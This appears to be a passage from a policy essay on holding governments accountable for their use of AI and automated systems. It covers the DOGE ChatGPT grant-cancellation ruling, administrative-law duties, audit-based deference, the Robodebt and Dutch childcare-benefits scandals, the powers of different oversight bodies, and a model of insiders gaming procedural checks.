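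*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT's entire analysis of a study of the plastics industry's influence on local policy was "#DEI". According to the Miami Herald, a former DOGE employee testified that he hadn't defined the term and didn't know how ChatGPT understood it.

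In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) held that the grant cancellations violated the right to free speech and the guarantee of equal protection. The government argued that ChatGPT had merely provided context. The judge replied that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so ChatGPT's classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She also held that DOGE officials had exercised decisive authority over the grants without statutory power to do so. Congress had given the power to award grants to the agency's chair, who must normally wait for an expert council's recommendation.

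The government would have lost even if the model had identified every DEI-related grant correctly, because the instruction it was used to carry out was unlawful. The ruling is therefore stronger authority on who is responsible for an AI system's output than on how accurate that output must be.

The case also shows that courts can uncover how a decision was made and reverse it, but slowly. The plaintiffs could use depositions and compulsory disclosure to find out how DOGE had chosen the grants, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026). The judge then ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere, as Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants Terminated* (2026) reports. But the ruling came a year after the lawsuit began. One plaintiff, Elizabeth Kadetsky,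 had a grant to write a book about a temple theft. The grant covered 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and the judge ruled a week after that period ended.

### Review of an agency's reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act requires American courts to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court overturned the decision, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court said that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of opinion.

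AI systems can easily cause agencies to make errors. A summary that leaves out everyone in shared housing may lead an agency to ignore an important aspect of the problem, and an invented citation may leave the agency's explanation without evidence.

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. An agency therefore can't defend its action with a better explanation that a language model writes after somebody sues. This protection is limited because the agency can reach the same result again for new reasons. The SEC did so when the *Chenery* dispute returned to it, and the Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

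Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that these rules require substantive human involvement in rulemaking. They derive several duties from existing law:

- An agency has to justify its use of a model, including how it chose the model, wrote the prompts and checked the results. Courts already require a similar defence of mathematical models.
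- Officials have to deliberate. DOGE proposed allowing a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal to abolish a rule, which Ascher and Lewis consider an abdication of that duty.
- Officials have to consider significant public comments. An appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach this duty. DOGE's plan allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment, or less than seven minutes for 40,000.
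- Officials may not have an "unalterably closed mind" in some proceedings. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has proved this, but they suggest that a prompt could make an AI system incapable of questioning its premises.

The duty to justify the model seems the most secure of these because it has close precedents and a judge can enforce it by reading the agency's explanation. The duty to deliberate is harder to enforce because American judges rarely question officials about their thinking. If the published reasons are sound, a judge may not care who drafted them. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave open how it applies when officials do more than approve a model's output. The Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini could test the argument, depending on how much work its staff do on the drafts afterwards.

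No American court seems to have ruled yet on whether using AI to help write a regulation makes the regulation unlawful. Former federal officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made with AI. Before people can challenge such a rule, they have to find out that the agency used AI. Student Defense, an advocacy group, is suing the Department of Education for records about its alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, has sued for records about AI tools for deregulation, after the government acknowledged its requests but did not supply the information.

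Enforcement may also lead to disputes. In May 2026 the US health department announced AERO, a programme that uses AI to re-score at least five years of audit data from organisations that receive $1 million or more a year in federal funds. The programme can lead to withheld payments or a ban on future funding. The National Law Review's *When the Auditor Is an Algorithm*, which argues the hospitals' side, says hospitals have strong grounds to sue because the department launched the programme without public comment. No court decision supports that claim yet.

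### Deference to audit

Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a language model read 40,000 letters correctly. Caputo therefore proposes "deference to audit". If an agency kept the required dossier, tested and monitored its system according to set standards, and obtained independent verification, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed, but not by asserting that AI in general is untrustworthy.

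Caputo prefers this to requiring more explanation, because an agency can explain an output convincingly without knowing what caused it. Ascher and Lewis put more weight on explanation, but the two approaches can be combined. An audit of the invented ministry's system could show how accurately it labelled letters from tenants, but not why the minister chose subsidy A, so a court would still need her reasons.

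The main objection is that audits can become paperwork. Peterson cites research on auditing that found demands for objectivity often produce systems that are easier to check formally than to judge on their merits. Caputo's own history of administrative law supports the objection, describing how courts came to rely on procedure instead of examining the substance, until changing one air-quality standard took a 200-page preamble. If an agency could earn deference by completing a dossier, it would have little reason to look for faults.

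Caputo expects the burden to be lighter this time because an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions. But reuse also makes a weak test more harmful. If the housing ministry tested its system on letters about rent and then used it for a consultation on homelessness, the result might not apply. The presumption should cover only the task and model version that the auditors tested. Auditors should also choose their own test cases, so that the agency can't tune the system to pass.

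Caputo proposes auditors inside each agency, outside auditors such as Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. Internal auditors know the system best but may share its designers' blind spots. The outside bodies would need more technical staff before courts could reasonably rely on them.

When an audit or a lawsuit finds a serious flaw, a court has to decide how much to undo. Suppose a fault affected 2% of a million benefit decisions. Cancelling all million would reopen 980,000 sound decisions and leave people waiting for money. Caputo suggests that courts could leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects the fault, or issue an order limited to the faulty part. If the system had wrongly refused eligible people across the board, he thinks cancellation might be necessary.

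### Why Robodebt lasted for years

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare-benefits affair both continued for years after people had warned about them. Official inquiries in both countries found that software was only part of the problem.

Robodebt used a simple income-averaging rule, not advanced AI. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lose her job, earn nothing more and claim benefits. The rule would put her income at A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden earnings in the months when she had none.

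The method was legally flawed because entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, which an annual average can't establish. According to the Royal Commission's 2023 report, lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that the method might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that reached the cabinet the following year still said that no change in the law was necessary.

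Managers then kept the scheme going. From 2017 a tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging, but the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. An appeal could have produced a published ruling that applied more widely. The national ombudsman also investigated in 2017, and the Royal Commission found that officials had misled him. The scheme began to collapse only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was invalid.

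The software made it possible to send far more notices. A Senate inquiry heard in 2017 that the number had risen from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Officials had previously checked many discrepancies with employers, but the automated scheme left people to disprove the average themselves. The calculation worked as its designers intended, so testing the software for errors would not have revealed the main problem.

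### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the most damaging fault was how officials and judges interpreted the law. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a mother received €10,000 in benefits but could prove only €900 of her €1,000 contribution, the tax authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019.

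Managers made matters worse by treating whole groups of parents as suspected fraudsters. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, which the authority did not pay at the time. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, concluded that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also criticised parliament, which had passed the law, and the administrative courts. The government resigned the next month.

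Software played a larger part in the Dutch case than in Australia because it helped choose whom to investigate. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that a risk-scoring model had considered whether applicants were Dutch nationals, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had also kept unnecessary records of dual nationality, which still covered about 1.4 million people in 2018. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have faced a ruinous debt.

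In both countries, the ombudsman saw the harm early but couldn't order anyone to stop. The bodies that could were slower to act or accepted the government's view of the law.

### Who can enforce the limits

The powers below vary between countries, and the times are typical rather than fixed.

| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can order | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Evidence that the parties bring or that a judge makes them disclose | Cancel a decision, stop a practice, restore money | Days for an emergency order, often a year or more for a judgment |
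| Audit offices | Most government files, systems and staff | Usually nothing; they publish findings and recommendations | Several months to more than a year |
| Ombudsmen | The files behind complaints, and officials' answers | Usually nothing; they recommend remedies | Months |
| Legislatures | Papers and testimony, though ministers may resist | Change the law, refuse money, and in many countries remove the government | A day for a question, sometimes years for an inquiry |
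| Data protection authorities | How a public body uses personal data | Stop the use of the data and, in many countries, impose a fine | Days for urgent orders, often more than a year for an investigation |
| The ministry, through its supplier contract | Whatever the contract's clauses on records and audits cover | Make the supplier hand over records, repair faults or repay money | Hours, if the contract says so |

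Courts have the strongest powers, but they can act only if somebody knows about the harm and sues. If the housing ministry's system misfiled letters from people in hostels, those people would probably never find out. An audit office is better able to find that kind of fault because it can open the log without waiting for a complaint. After the Friday publication, by contrast, everyone would know what had happened, and a member of parliament could question the minister on Monday.

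A government could make weaker bodies such as ombudsmen and auditors more effective by letting them refer legal questions directly to a court. In Australia, this might have produced a ruling on income averaging in 2017. It would help less where judges accept the government's reading of the law, as the Dutch court did for years.

Data protection authorities can act without a lawsuit, but their fines have a limited effect on governments. In December 2021, the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully processing the nationality data of parents who applied for childcare benefits. The cabinet had resigned over the benefits scandal nearly a year earlier. One public body paid another, and the fine did not compensate the parents. An early order to stop using the data would have been more useful.

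A supplier contract is the quickest way for the ministry to get evidence that only the supplier holds. The contract should require the supplier to freeze its records within an hour of a request, report incidents within a day, and help with an investigation at no extra charge. Caputo recommends rights to audit the system and switch suppliers, and access to data for the agency, courts and legislatures. If the supplier claims its methods are secret, a judge can let the challengers' experts examine them in confidence.

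A ministry's contractual rights against an AI supplier are less useful if the ministry can't manage without that supplier, because it can't credibly threaten to end the contract. Large AI companies may also refuse to change their standard terms for one ministry. Caputo suggests that governments may need to develop their own systems for the most important public functions. Enforcing a contract can't correct a ministry's own unlawful policy, such as the income-averaging rule in Robodebt, which came from the government.

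### When the government changes

A government that wants to get round all these protections may come to control them. In Peterson's model, abuse can be open or can follow the correct procedure. The humanities grants case was open abuse, since DOGE staff ignored the process that Congress had set and left a record of what they asked ChatGPT. A more patient successor could follow the procedure and revise a proposal until it passed the checks.

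In the model, ρ is the chance that one attempt both passes the checks and can do serious harm, and ψ is the chance that it stays in force long enough to matter. If insiders can make *M* attempts at each of *N* decision points, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − ρψ)ᴹᴺ

As an illustration, if ρ is 0.2% and ψ is 50%, 20 attempts at each of 50 decision points give about a 63% chance of success. Limiting insiders to two attempts at each point cuts that chance to about 10%. If courts instead act faster and halve ψ, it falls to 39%. Doing both reduces it to about 5%. The danger could be greater than calculated, because a tactic that works in one agency may also work in others with similar checks.

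Peterson recommends limits on repeated attempts, a separation between the people who test proposals and those who put them into effect, and faster ways to challenge and reverse decisions. In his model, giving overseers better records always reduces the risk, while making checks more predictable for insiders increases it. Governments often do both at once. A ministry could instead give auditors the full results but tell the officials who draft proposals less about why one failed, although honest officials would then find it harder to correct their mistakes.

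Replacing staff with an AI system removes people who might refuse or leak an instruction to apply a rule selectively. Peterson expects that once an agency has built its routines around such a system, later governments will only partly repair the system because replacing it costs too much. A ministry should therefore keep enough trained staff to do essential work without the system.

A new government can also weaken the checks openly, as the United States did for some tools when it changed its high-impact test in 2025. It can also dismiss auditors who depend on the executive. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. Putting the main limits in a statute would make them harder to remove, and having auditors report to the legislature would do the same for auditors, though neither measure helps much if the same party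 controls the executive and the legislature.

An elected government may change its predecessor's policies, so these protections should make changes to the system's limits visible and slow, but not impossible. For example, extending the system's permissions could require a published reason and a waiting period. Suppose the invented ministry gets a new minister who dislikes subsidy A. She could have the system compare the options 200 times, using a different defensible forecast of evictions each time, and publish only the run in which A came last. Every run might comply with the mandate. If the ministry had to publish the number of runs and the range of results, readers could see how she had reached that ranking.
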